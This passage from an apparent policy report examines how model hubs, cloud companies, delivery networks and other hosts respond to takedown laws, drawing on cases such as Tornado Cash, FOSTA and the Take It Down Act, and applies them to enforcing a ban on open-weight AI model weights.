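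The same day, GitHub removed the project's source code and suspended the accounts of several contributors. The Treasury had not told code-sharing sites to delete anything in its announcement. But under US sanctions law, a company can owe a civil penalty without knowing it has broken the rules, and the maximum was then about $330,000 per violation. Willful violations can lead to prison. GitHub had much less to lose by deleting a free project.

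Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thought this went too far and put a copy of the code back on GitHub for teaching and research. In September the Treasury published guidance explaining that Americans could copy the code, discuss it and make it available online. GitHub restored the original repositories later that month, at first in read-only form.

Much later, in November 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers in sanctioning Tornado Cash. Part of Tornado Cash consists of programs that run on a public network and that nobody can alter or switch off. The judges reasoned that nobody owns such programs, so they are not property that the Treasury could block. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025.

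GitHub removed the code in less than a day, while the legal question took more than two years to resolve. A page of official guidance brought the code back after about six weeks. A ban on weights would raise similar doubts about research papers, training code and tools for running models. If the authority waited until after the ban to say what was still legal, hosts would probably remove much of this material in the meantime.

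### What closed after FOSTA

FOSTA, the 2018 law that exposed websites to prosecution for promoting prostitution, led sites to close sections before it was in force. The Senate passed it on March 21, and the president signed it on April 11. Within two days of the Senate vote, the classified advertising site Craigslist had closed its entire personals section, telling users that it couldn't take the legal risk without endangering the rest of its business. The discussion site Reddit closed several forums about escorts and paid dating the same week.

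Craigslist removed its whole personals section, although most people who used it were looking for a date. The company could not cheaply separate their advertisements from those selling sex, and the section was a small part of a business that earned its money elsewhere. Craigslist had held out much longer under weaker pressure. In 2010 it removed only its "adult" section, after 17 state attorneys general had complained, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

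Prosecutors hardly used the new law. By March 2021 they had brought one case for the aggravated form of the offense, against the owner of cityxguide.com. In an earlier case in 2019, the judge acquitted the defendant of the ordinary offense before the jury could consider it. One person had sued for damages under the law, and a court dismissed the suit. Officials told GAO that the law was still new and that they already had success with racketeering and money laundering charges. Prosecutors used those older laws in most of the 11 cases that GAO found against such sites from 2014 to 2020.

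Critics treated the report as proof that FOSTA had failed. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO director responsible for the report, told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that this conclusion "may be premature" after only three years, though she agreed that the law had produced no wave of prosecutions. One very visible seizure may have mattered more to hosts than the number of prosecutions. On April 6, five days before FOSTA became law, federal agents seized Backpage, the largest site for buying and selling sex. GAO says the two events were too close together to tell which changed the market, although Craigslist and Reddit had acted before either one.

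Unlike Craigslist, many sites that existed to advertise sex closed or suspended their American operations, while others moved their servers, hosting contracts and domain registrations abroad, mainly to Europe. Police also lost a source of information, because Backpage had generally answered legal requests, whereas a request to a foreign government could take months or years. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* adds that sex workers probably faced more danger after losing sites they had used to find clients and exchange information.

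A ban on weights could divide hosts in much the same way. A general cloud company has little reason to risk its business for one model, and might drop a whole category of files if it couldn't tell which ones were banned. A site set up to share banned models would have a strong reason to move. FOSTA's test was the operator's intent, so general sites had to guess how much to remove. A list of banned models would make that clearer.

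### One company, two reporting forms

In all three cases, the company's behavior might have had causes other than the law. A small experiment on X, formerly Twitter, comes closer to isolating the law's effect. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues made 50 nude images of people who did not exist and posted them from ten accounts. They reported half the images as copyright infringement and the other half under X's own rule against sharing nude images of people without their consent.

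X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the other 25 images in three weeks and took no action against the accounts that had posted them.

The material was similar and the company was the same, so X evidently could remove such images within about a day. Each account posted several images, so the 50 results aren't fully independent. But even if accounts are counted instead of images, the chance that all five punished accounts would be in the copyright group by luck is 1 in 252. The experiment is weaker evidence about other hosts because it covers one company, whose owner had recently loosened its moderation. It also took place before the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* reduced the legal risk of ignoring copyright notices.

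### The Take It Down Act

Victims of intimate images published without consent no longer have to rely on copyright to get them removed. Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, has required platforms to remove such images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can seek $53,088 per violation, according to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

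The FTC wrote to at least 15 large companies on May 11 to remind them of the deadline, opened a website for complaints on May 19, and sent a dozen warnings the next day, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The warnings went to companies selling "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The FTC told these companies that they appeared to have no process for removal requests, but it did not formally find that they had broken the law.

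Most large platforms had at least set up a way to complain. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 of them three times in the week before the deadline and found a way to report content on every one except Apple's App Store. Some were hard to find. Bluesky's was under "Adult content" and required an account, so a victim who didn't use Bluesky would have had to sign up to report anything.

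A form is easier to check than a removal, and there is far less evidence on whether platforms meet the 48-hour deadline. The Act doesn't require them to publish figures, though many already publish voluntary reports on other kinds of removal (Techdirt, 2026). Advocates quoted in Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) complained that nobody outside the companies could see how they decided which posts to take down. In late September the FTC was still asking the public to report platforms that had missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). A hosting duty for weights should therefore require large hosts to publish how long each removal took after the order. The sample clause requires only governments to publish figures.

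The $53,088 fine would be just enough to deter the hub described earlier. That hub would lose $2,000 by removing a free model and had a one in twenty chance of punishment, so its expected fine would be about $2,650. The fine wouldn't deter a company that earned $1 million from selling access to the same model. Platforms that receive thousands of complaints risk more, because ignoring 1,000 requests could cost them $53 million if each counted as a violation.

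### Sites that ignored the threat

Some companies reacted to the Take It Down Act a year before its 48-hour rule applied. The House passed the bill on April 28, 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for fake pornography of real people, closed permanently and said that a "critical service provider" had cut it off. Nobody has confirmed that the provider was reacting to the vote. Civitai, a major site for sharing image models, also changed its policies because it expected stricter scrutiny.

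Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other sites. For 23 weeks, they compared the deepfake sections with a weighted average of each site's other pornographic sections, which had followed the same path before the vote and the closure. They used this average to estimate what would have happened without those two events.

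The deepfake section of one site received about 737 more posts a week than expected, and the section for AI-generated images on another received about 103 more. A 4chan board where people mostly asked others to make such images received about 3,300 more. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that any of the three sites was taking images down.

The study shows that sites built around deepfakes didn't remove them merely because Congress had passed the Act. The service provider that dropped MrDeepfakes had more influence on that site than the Act's passage had on the three sites in the study. The figures can't show that the Act failed, because the study ended in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove anything on request. They also can't show that the Act and the closure caused the whole increase. At the first site the rise began in March, before the House vote, perhaps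 because a British law was coming into force. AI image tools were also improving and spreading throughout the period, which would have increased deepfakes more than the ordinary pornography used for comparison.

### How often hosts remove the wrong thing

A host that fears a penalty may also remove lawful files. The most detailed evidence on bad takedown requests comes from copyright. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of about 1,800 requests from more than 108 million sent over six months in 2013. Nearly all of the requests went to Google's search engine, and most came from automated systems working for copyright owners.

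In 4.2% of the requests, the material complained of clearly wasn't the work that the sender claimed to own. If that rate held for all 108 million requests, about 4.5 million targeted the wrong material. In 28.4% of the requests, there were other reasons to doubt that the notice was valid, such as a possible fair use defense or a failure to identify the material properly.

The two figures don't measure the same kind of error. A notice with a doubtful claim may still be right, and only a court could settle many of the fair use questions. The sample consisted of requests, not hosts' decisions, so it didn't measure how often hosts removed lawful material. In a smaller set of notices to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, about seven in ten were questionable, but one sender accounted for more than half of that set.

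Companies that received notices told the researchers that they often removed material when in doubt, because they could be sued for wrongly refusing a notice but risked little by removing material by mistake. Many smaller companies received few notices and still read each one. Copyright owners described having to search endlessly for copies that reappeared as soon as a host removed them. Their supporters criticized the study for relying on notices to Google, which had helped fund it, and argued that a 4.2% rate of clear mistakes was low for a system of that size.

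In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested hosts directly by putting a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli, long out of copyright, on the servers of ten Dutch internet companies. The group then complained from a free email account in the name of an invented society that claimed to own the text. Seven companies removed it. Ten companies are too few to give a reliable rate, and they may be more careful today, but it is hard to blame the removals on a difficult legal question, because the page itself made clear that the writer had been dead for more than a century.

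Newer European evidence is harder to interpret. In 2024 the Future of Free Speech, an American research center, published a study of comments that had disappeared from popular Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Lawyers judged that between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were legal, depending on the country and platform. But the researchers couldn't see who had deleted a comment or why, so they couldn't tell how many deletions followed a notice. Platforms and page owners may remove legal comments under their own rules, and spam is usually legal. The researchers also collected the comments before the Digital Services Act's main duties took effect.

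Critics expect the Take It Down Act to make the problem worse. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, the large fines and the protection for platforms that wrongly remove something in good faith create a "shoot first, ask questions never" system. She is particularly worried about false complaints against transgender people, sex workers and political opponents. Supporters would answer that victims suffer while the images remain online, and that a longer investigation would usually end in removal anyway.

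A hub could reasonably take longer over a model that might be derived from a banned one than over an intimate image. Wrongly removing a lawful model might stop updates to thousands of users' products, and nobody is humiliated by a two-day delay in removing a banned one. An official order should also be more reliable than the average copyright notice, since the authority would have compared the file with the original and a court would review the order. Rivals and cranks could still complain to the hub directly, and if the law penalized late removals and excused all wrongful ones, most hubs would act on those complaints.

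### What went with a quick removal

| Law or rule | The most a company risked | How it identified the target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok law | $5,000 per US user | By name | Apple and Google removed the app on the deadline |
| Tornado Cash sanctions | About $330,000 per violation, or prison if willful | By name, without saying whether the code was included | GitHub removed the code the same day |
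| FOSTA | Up to 25 years in prison for an operator | By the operator's intent | Craigslist closed its personals before the law was signed |
| Copyright notices to X | Up to $150,000 per work | By a notice about a particular image | X removed 25 of 25 images within 25 hours |
| X's own nudity rule | No legal penalty | By a report about a particular image | X removed none of 25 images in 21 days |
| Take It Down Act | $53,088 per violation | By a victim's request | 15 of 16 platforms had a reporting route by the deadline |

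The evidence is strongest that hosts respond to credible enforcement. On the weekend of January 18, 2025, Oracle and Akamai reversed their decisions about supporting TikTok within a day, after they changed their view of whether anybody would collect the penalty. The penalty and the app it applied to stayed the same. FOSTA complicates this, because Craigslist gave up a popular service over a law that prosecutors would barely use, though Craigslist had to decide before anyone knew how little they would use it. Hosts may fear a new law most before the first year of enforcement figures comes out, so the authority would need to bring a few early cases to keep them complying.

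Identifying the specific material to remove seems to affect how much a company removes more than whether it acts. X received reports about particular images under both of its procedures but ignored those made under one of them, so identifying the material wasn't enough without a legal threat. When the threat was serious but its limits were vague, as with FOSTA and the Tornado Cash code, companies removed more than the law required.

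The evidence is weakest on how large the penalty needs to be. Penalties of hundreds of billions of dollars may have been necessary to make Oracle act, because it stood to lose a major customer. X and GitHub acted under far smaller penalties because the material earned them almost nothing. This fits the earlier calculation of fines against gains, but it doesn't show how large the penalty for a hub should be.

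The six cases in the table can't settle much. They all concern American rules, and most involve large American companies with money and staff within reach of a court. They are also cases that journalists or researchers noticed, and a host that quietly ignored a law is less likely to be among them. The Ukrainian host that DISH sued is one of the few such hosts that became known. In the TikTok case, the huge penalty, the named target and the threat of enforcement all arrived together, so we can't tell which of them was necessary for the companies' first decision to withdraw.

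Once a hosting duty was in force, a government could cheaply get better evidence by repeating the X experiment on model hubs with harmless test files. It could send some hubs a formal order and others an ordinary complaint, then compare how long each file stayed up.

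## What model hubs, clouds and delivery networks would each do

Copies of one banned model could be on a model hub, in a private cloud account and on a delivery network's servers at the same time. The three companies would earn different amounts from the file and know different things about it, so a fine large enough to deter one of them might have no effect on another.

### When a host refuses a file

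The earlier comparison of fines and gains left out the cost of checking a file. With that cost included, a company that cares only about money will refuse to keep a file when:

> p × F > V + C

Let *p* be the chance that an authority penalizes a hosting company for keeping a banned file, *F* the penalty, *V* what the company would earn by keeping the file, and *C* the cost of checking that it is banned. The company does better by checking and removing the file only if *F* exceeds (*V* + *C*) / *p*.

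Hugging Face's accounts give a rough value of *V* for a hub. The company earns about $150 million a year and hosts more than 3 million models, according to Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision*. That is about $50 per model, but a few models attract nearly all the downloads. If revenue followed downloads, each of the most popular 1.5% would bring in about $3,300 a year, and each of the others about 41 cents. Hugging Face actually earns its money from paid services, so these figures are only a guide. All the other figures in this table are assumptions:

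| Company and file | V | C | p | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub, popular model | $3,300 | $200 | 1 in 20 | $70,000 |
| Hub, obscure model | $0.41 | $200 | 1 in 20 | $4,000 |
| Cloud, file behind a public link | $430 | $500 | 1 in 20 | $18,600 |
| Cloud, private copy belonging to a large customer | $2 million | $5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $2 billion |
| Delivery network, one file | $1,000 | $500 | 1 in 20 | $30,000 |
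| Delivery network, a customer's whole site | $100,000 | $500 | 1 in 20 | $2 million |

The $430 is a year's storage fee for a file the size of Kimi K3, at $23 per terabyte per month. The penalty needed for the private copy is so high because customers might leave a cloud company that opened their files, and an authority would rarely learn that the copy existed. A fine that works against hubs would not make a cloud company search its customers' storage.

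The cost of checking (*C*) matters most when a hub receives a complaint that may be wrong. Suppose the penalty is high enough that the hub won't leave the file up unchecked, and half of such complaints are right. If the hub removes the file without checking, it always loses the file's value (*V*), whereas if it spends $200 to check, it loses that value only half the time. Checking is cheaper when *C* is less than (1 − *q*) × *V*, where *q* is the chance that the complaint is right. That amount is $1,650 for the popular model, so the hub would check, but only about 20 cents for the obscure model, so the hub would delete the file without checking.

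The makers of little-used lawful models would therefore suffer most of the mistakes. An official order that includes the evidence reduces this problem, because the authority has already done the checking.

The rule leaves out fear of prison, bad publicity, a company's principles and the possibility that the company will leave the country.

### What hubs have removed so far

Model hubs have mostly decided for themselves what to take down. Hugging Face's first terms of service, in 2021, let it delete anything it had "a concern" about, but contained almost nothing on how it would judge models. When GPT-4chan appeared the following year, the company had to improvise. According to Gorwa and Veale, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticized the model three days after the upload but offered to leave it up if its maker added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors run it from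 the page. Staff later blocked it completely, and one of them explained that they had found no way to limit it to research.

Since 2023 Hugging Face's rules have prohibited content that violates "any applicable law or regulation", so it could remove banned weights under its existing rules. But Gorwa and Veale find that hubs generally prefer to make a model harder to reach rather than remove it. A hub can require users to log in or accept conditions, disable one-click use, or keep the model off its front page. In 2018 GitHub let only logged-in users download a popular program for swapping faces in videos, and it seems to have dropped that restriction the next year. Such measures deter casual visitors but would do little to enforce a ban, since anyone who logs in can keep the file.

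Hubs have also reversed removals when developers protested. In October 2020 the American recording industry had GitHub take down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. GitHub restored it after an outcry and legal advice, then set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar claims. The next year GitHub removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software. Security researchers often publish such code once a fix is available, and many were angry, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then adopted a policy aimed at attackers who used its servers to deliver malicious software. A hub that enforced a ban on weights would annoy some of the people it depends on for uploads, which the 41-cent figure doesn't take into account.

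It can be hard for outsiders to establish why a hub removed a model. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping's singing voice. Staff cited the license of the underlying software, which prohibited political use. The company first redacted parts of the removal request and later said the rights holder had sent it. Gorwa and Veale could not determine whether Chinese officials had applied pressure. A treaty could reduce such doubts by requiring hubs to publish each order they receive, with the uploader's personal details removed.

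Civitai, a site for sharing image models, started with almost no moderation. In 2023 it introduced rules against sexual images of real people and promised that staff would review new images from models of real people. But the review seems to have applied only if the uploader had labeled the model as depicting a real person. In response to the new rules, one user reported spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case they disappeared. In 2024 Civitai launched Vault, a private storage service that lets users keep a model after the site has deleted it. An order under a hosting duty should cover these private copies as well as the public page.

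When Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users moved many of them to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the models were still there more than a week after another news site had written about them. Transformer then sent Hugging Face a list of links. The company removed some of the models but left others up, and it did not ban the accounts that had uploaded them. The models broke Hugging Face's own rules and the list should have made them easy to remove, so the company probably left some up because it faced no penalty for doing so.

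### Undressing tools and models without safeguards

Hugging Face also lets users publish small web applications, called Spaces, that run models on the company's computers. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) of the research group AI Forensics examined the most popular Spaces for producing images and video. Using an AI model to review the code, they found that 3% checked their output for explicit images and none checked users' requests. They also tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces with an artificial photograph of a person, and seven undressed the person on request.

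Bouchaud and Semenzin then published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. The Spaces received 1,081 different requests in one week, of which 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualize the person in a photograph. The percentages are approximate because an AI model classified the requests and the researchers checked only a sample.

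Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, that the company had reportedly admitted a "gap" in its safeguards (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). It had also reportedly said that filtering requests or scanning output across the whole site was technically impossible. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried to do either.

Hugging Face has more control over these tools than over a downloaded file, because it can switch off a Space at any time, but it was still slow to act. The comparison with banned weights is somewhat unfair to the company, since a general image editor has many lawful uses and someone has to decide which tools are unacceptable. An authority would make that decision if there were a list of banned weights.

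In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems designed to undress people. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, it was due to apply from December 2, subject to approval by the EU's member governments. The ban should provide some of the first evidence on how a hub reacts when lawmakers ban a type of AI tool.

The company's treatment of models for cyberattacks has been inconsistent too. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up the same uploader's other modified version, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. It also left up models that other makers openly promoted for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain the difference.

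The site's rules forbid models designed to break into computers, but removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove that its maker had this purpose. In July, more than 6,500 models, about 0.2% of those on the site, were tagged as uncensored or similar. At an hour per model, four people could have reviewed them all in less than a year, which would have been feasible for a company of this size.

Based on this record, Hugging Face would probably remove a model named in an official order if ignoring the order carried a real penalty. It would be much less likely to search for derivatives without being told to. The authority should expect to do most of that searching itself or pay someone else to do it.

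### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face may soon belong to Nvidia, a chipmaker with far more money and a different reason to keep models online. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. The purchase still needs regulators' approval, and the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

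Nvidia wants people to use open-weight models because running them requires chips. Several of its largest customers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, are developing their own chips, and Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia regards open-weight models as a core source of future revenue. Profit from chips could therefore greatly increase *V*. If keeping one popular model online brought Nvidia an extra $5 million in such profit, a penalty with a 1 in 20 chance of being imposed would have to exceed $100 million to deter it.

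One model would rarely be worth that much to Nvidia, though, because most people who lost access to it would run another, often on the same chips. A ban on all large open-weight models would cost Nvidia far more, so the company has a much stronger reason to oppose a broad ban in Congress than to disobey an order about one file. It also needs US export licenses to sell some of its best chips abroad, which is another reason to avoid fighting the government over a single model.

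Nvidia's public statements fit this interpretation. In July 2026, Nvidia and the AI developer Anthropic opposed blanket bans on open-weight models and urged regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). A short list of dangerous models would be easier to reconcile with that position than a compute cap covering every large model. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". The promise protects competing developers, but Nvidia could hardly use it to defend hosting a banned model.

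A larger owner could also face larger fines. If fines were capped at 6% of turnover, as under the Digital Services Act, the maximum would be about $9 million based on Hugging Face's own revenue and many billions based on Nvidia's. A law on weights should state whether "turnover" includes the parent company's.

The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, as Stan (2026) reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. One dominant hub makes a hosting duty easier to enforce, because an authority can send most of its orders to the same place. If developers came to distrust a hub owned by a chipmaker and spread their models across several others, the authority would have more companies to watch. Hugging Face itself seems to have worried about losing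 its independence. According to Fortune, it turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 because it did not want a single dominant investor.

### Chinese models and ModelScope

Many of the files a ban would cover are likely to be Chinese. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the download study, put Chinese models at about 17% of recent downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, slightly ahead of American ones. By December 2026, Hugging Face had described Chinese models as the leaders in open AI in a report, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

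The United States could act against these models without a treaty. SiliconANGLE reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on a trade blacklist, which would have effectively stopped American companies from using their models without a license. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on the laboratories.

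Sanctions identify a developer but give little indication of which files are illegal. Judging by GitHub's reaction to the Tornado Cash listing, Hugging Face would probably close a sanctioned developer's account within a day or so. It would then have to guess what to do about other people's derivatives of the developer's models. Qwen models alone have so many derivatives that a wrong guess could lead Hugging Face to remove many lawful products.

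ModelScope, Alibaba's hub, would remain available. Hugging Face has been inaccessible from mainland China since 2023, so Chinese developers already use ModelScope and unofficial copies of Hugging Face's files. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, so it would lose more by removing them than an independent host would. But ModelScope would almost certainly remove whatever the Chinese government told it to, because the government can impose penalties that Alibaba could not ignore. An order from Washington or Brussels would have much less effect, unless it threatened Alibaba's business abroad.

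If China joined the treaty and enforced it, the two largest sources of open-weight models could close at about the same time. Otherwise, a user in Ohio could still download a banned Qwen model from ModelScope after Hugging Face had removed it.

### What a cloud company can see

A hub can read everything its users publish, but a cloud company often can't. The difference depends mainly on who holds the encryption keys.

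Large cloud companies usually encrypt stored files and keep the keys themselves, so they could open a file, though their contracts and privacy laws limit when they may do so. Some customers manage their own keys and can withdraw the provider's access. Others encrypt a file on their own computers before uploading it, so the provider receives only scrambled data.

The provider still knows who pays for the account, how large its files are and how much data leaves it. It can often see file names too, but a customer can disguise them. None of this identifies a model reliably. Two people who encrypt the same weights with different keys produce two different files, so a hash of the original weights will match neither. A file exactly as large as a listed model is a clue, but a customer can hide the size by splitting the file.

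A cloud provider that rents out computers can tell that a customer's chips are busy, and for how long, but normally not which model they are running. Some newer chips also encrypt data while processing it, so even an employee with access to the machine could not read the weights.

### Public links, private copies and paid use

When a file is shared through **a public link**, the cloud company hosting it is in much the same position as a hub. An authority can open the link, compare the file with the banned model and send the company the exact address. The company can then disable the link without looking at anything else in the account. If the uploader has encrypted the file and posted the password on a forum, the authority can decrypt the copy it downloaded and include the result in the order.

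Distributing a very large model this way can also be expensive. At 9 cents per gigabyte, each download of Kimi K3 would cost the account holder about $140, and a thousand downloads would cost about $140,000. Few hobbyists would pay that for long. But a five-gigabyte model would cost only 45 cents per download, and some providers don't charge for downloads at all.

Under the sample clause, a cloud company that learned of a **private copy** would have to cut off access to it, but the company would have no practical way to find one by itself. Orders would depend on tips from employees or evidence from criminal investigations. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act also restricts what a provider can voluntarily tell the government about the contents of customers' files.

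The company should block access to the weights first and delete them later, because the customer may be a laboratory licensed to hold them, and if it isn't, the file may be evidence. Where the company can't isolate one file, it might suspend the whole account, which could take a business's payroll or medical records offline. An order for private storage should therefore specify how much of the account the company may block.

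A stricter law could make cloud companies scan private files before customers encrypted them. This would expose everyone's data to find a few copies that their owners weren't sharing. The gain would be small, because a hosting duty is meant to stop new downloads.

**Paid use** of a banned model is easiest to stop when the cloud company runs the service. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to open-weight models, including Chinese ones. They choose each model in their catalogs, so they can't claim not to know what it is. They would probably withdraw a banned model on the deadline, as the app stores did with TikTok. Customers would have to rebuild any product that relied on it, so a few weeks' notice would help them a lot.

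Enforcement is harder when a customer rents machines from a cloud company and sells access to a banned model running on them. The customer knows what is running and the cloud company may not, so the authority should send its first order to the customer. An inspector could buy access and test the model's responses. If the customer ignored the order, the authority could turn to the cloud company, which would only have to switch off the machines identified in the order.

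A cloud company can also put pressure on a hub whose files it stores. It would be unlikely to disconnect Hugging Face, which hosts 3 million models, over one disputed derivative. But it could drop a site with a few hundred users over a similar dispute, because the fees that site pays may not even cover a lawyer's time.

### What a delivery network can block

Deleting a delivery network's temporary copy of a file achieves little while the original stays online, because the network fetches the file again when the next user requests it. To stop deliveries, the network has to refuse requests for that file's address.

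The host can then send the file directly, but this is slow for a very large model. A server with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could deliver about seven copies of Kimi K3 a day, or more than 2,000 copies of a five-gigabyte model. Losing a delivery network would therefore hurt a small site that distributed the largest models much more than one that offered compressed versions. Either site could sign up with a different network or use peer-to-peer sharing.

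Some networks also hide the address of the company that hosts the file, partly to protect it from attacks. An authority that wants the file removed has to know who that company is. Requiring networks to identify the host within a day of receiving an order might accomplish more than requiring them to delete temporary copies, and it would affect nobody else.

Delivery networks have cut off customers' entire sites before. In 2022 Cloudflare, an American company that runs one of the largest networks, blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for organizing harassment. Gorwa and Veale suggest that governments and campaigners might similarly drive a hub that refused all moderation off the ordinary web. Kiwi Farms later returned through other providers, so the tactic may only interrupt a site with determined operators.

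### Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy has gone furthest in making technical intermediaries block material quickly. Its Piracy Shield system began operating in February 2024, mainly to stop illegal broadcasts of football matches. Rights holders enter the domain names and IP addresses of offending sites on a platform run by the regulator AGCOM, and internet access providers must block them within 30 minutes, without waiting for a judge.

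A delivery network can place thousands of unrelated websites behind one numerical address, so blocking that address makes all of them unreachable. This happened with a Cloudflare address in the system's first month. In October 2024 the system blocked part of Google Drive, and people in Italy lost access to their files for several hours.

AGCOM also wanted Cloudflare to take part. Besides its delivery network, Cloudflare runs a free directory service that turns website names into numerical addresses, which people can use to get around blocks by their access provider. In 2025 AGCOM ordered the company to stop looking up the reported names and routing traffic to the reported addresses. Cloudflare refused, and in January 2026 AGCOM announced a fine of just over €14 million, about 1% of its worldwide turnover.

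Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company would fight the fine. He objected that the system lacked judicial oversight, and threatened to remove Cloudflare's servers from Italian cities and end its free services there. The company earned almost nothing from the pirate broadcasts, but it wanted to avoid building a filter into a service that people use worldwide and encouraging other governments to ask for the same thing. Under the decision rule, the burden of complying far outweighed the value of the material.

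A ban on weights could avoid much of this conflict. The 30-minute deadline exists because a football broadcast loses most of its value when the match ends. A model stays useful for months, so an authority has time to identify the exact file and its host. An order to stop delivering one file from one customer's site would also burden a network much less than an order to filter every lookup. Blocking by IP address should be a last resort, and the authority should first check which other sites share the address.

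### Access providers and search engines

An access provider can usually see which website a customer visits, but encryption hides the page and the file. It could therefore block all of Hugging Face but not a single model on it. Blocking makes sense only for a site that exists mainly to share banned weights, and customers can get around it with a virtual private network, a service that routes their traffic through another company.

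A search engine can remove a link to a particular page quickly and cheaply. This would help most with small sites that people can't find otherwise. It would help less with a large hub, where visitors can use the site's own search box. Links also circulate on forums and in chat groups. Search engines would probably comply, since one link is worth almost nothing to them.

### The companies compared

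The responses below assume an official order and a penalty that the company believes an authority will impose.

| Company | Knowledge of the file | Ability to remove it | Likely response | Likely collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model hub | Can read the file and its description | Full, including copies it recognizes | Removes the named file but rarely looks for derivatives | Obscure lawful models, if it also acts on unchecked complaints |
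| Hub set up to share banned models | Knows what it offers | Full | Ignores the order or moves abroad | Little |
| ModelScope | Can read the file and its description | Full | Obeys the Chinese government and may ignore others | Models that the government dislikes for other reasons |
| Cloud, public link | Can open the file, unless the uploader encrypted it | Can disable the link | Disables it quickly | Other files, if it suspends the account |
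| Cloud, private copy | Sees the account, size and traffic, and the contents only with a key | Can block access | Acts on an order but does not search | The customer's lawful data |
| Company selling use of a model | Knows the model, since it chose it | Can end the service, but not delete others' copies | Withdraws the model by the deadline | Products that rely on the model |
| Delivery network | Knows the file's address and the site behind it | Can stop its own deliveries only | Blocks one file, but resists general filtering | Unrelated sites, if it blocks a shared address |
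| Access provider | Sees the site but not the file | None, though it can block the site | Blocks the site | Every lawful file on the site |
| Search engine | Knows the page's address and text | Can remove the link only | Removes the link | News and research pages |

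## Measuring whether access to banned weights falls

People can keep getting a banned model even if hosts obey every order. The LLaMA torrent, for example, stayed online after Meta sent takedown notices. A government therefore has to measure separately whether hosts remove the listed files and whether people can still get the model or run it.

### What to count

Compliance is fairly easy to measure, because the authority knows which files it has listed and when it sent each order. It can try every address once a day and record how many still work. It should report the median time to removal and the times for the slowest tenth of cases, since a few slow hosts can supply everyone who wants the weights.

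A high removal rate doesn't mean that the model is hard to get. Suppose that many small hosts hold 200 altered copies of a banned model, and each copy has a 99% chance of removal, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy stays online is:

> 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

So hosts could remove 99% of the copies, and people would probably still be able to download the model. This assumes that each copy's removal is independent of the others. If one hub held all 200 as exact copies, a single hash check would probably remove them together.

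A more direct way to measure access is to ask people who don't have the model to look for it. The authority could give 50 ordinary computer users an hour and 50 engineers a day, then record how many found a working download and how long they took. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the model was getting harder to find.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
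| Files still reachable | Listed files that still download, divided by all listed files | One remaining copy can supply everybody |
| Time to removal | Hours from the order to the removal | It leaves out the time the authority took to find the file |
| Re-upload rate | New copies found each month for every 100 removed | It falls if uploaders disguise their files better |
| Downloads | Hubs' own counts, plus the number of computers sharing a torrent | Some automated systems fetch the same file again and again, and private sharing leaves no public record |
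| Search time | How long testers need to find a working copy | Real users may be more skilled or more determined |
| Paid use | Companies openly selling access, and their prices | It misses internal use and models sold under another name |

Paid use may be the most informative of these measures for a very large model, because few people can run one themselves. If no company openly sold access to a banned model of this size, most potential users would be unable to use it, even if its weights were still easy to find.

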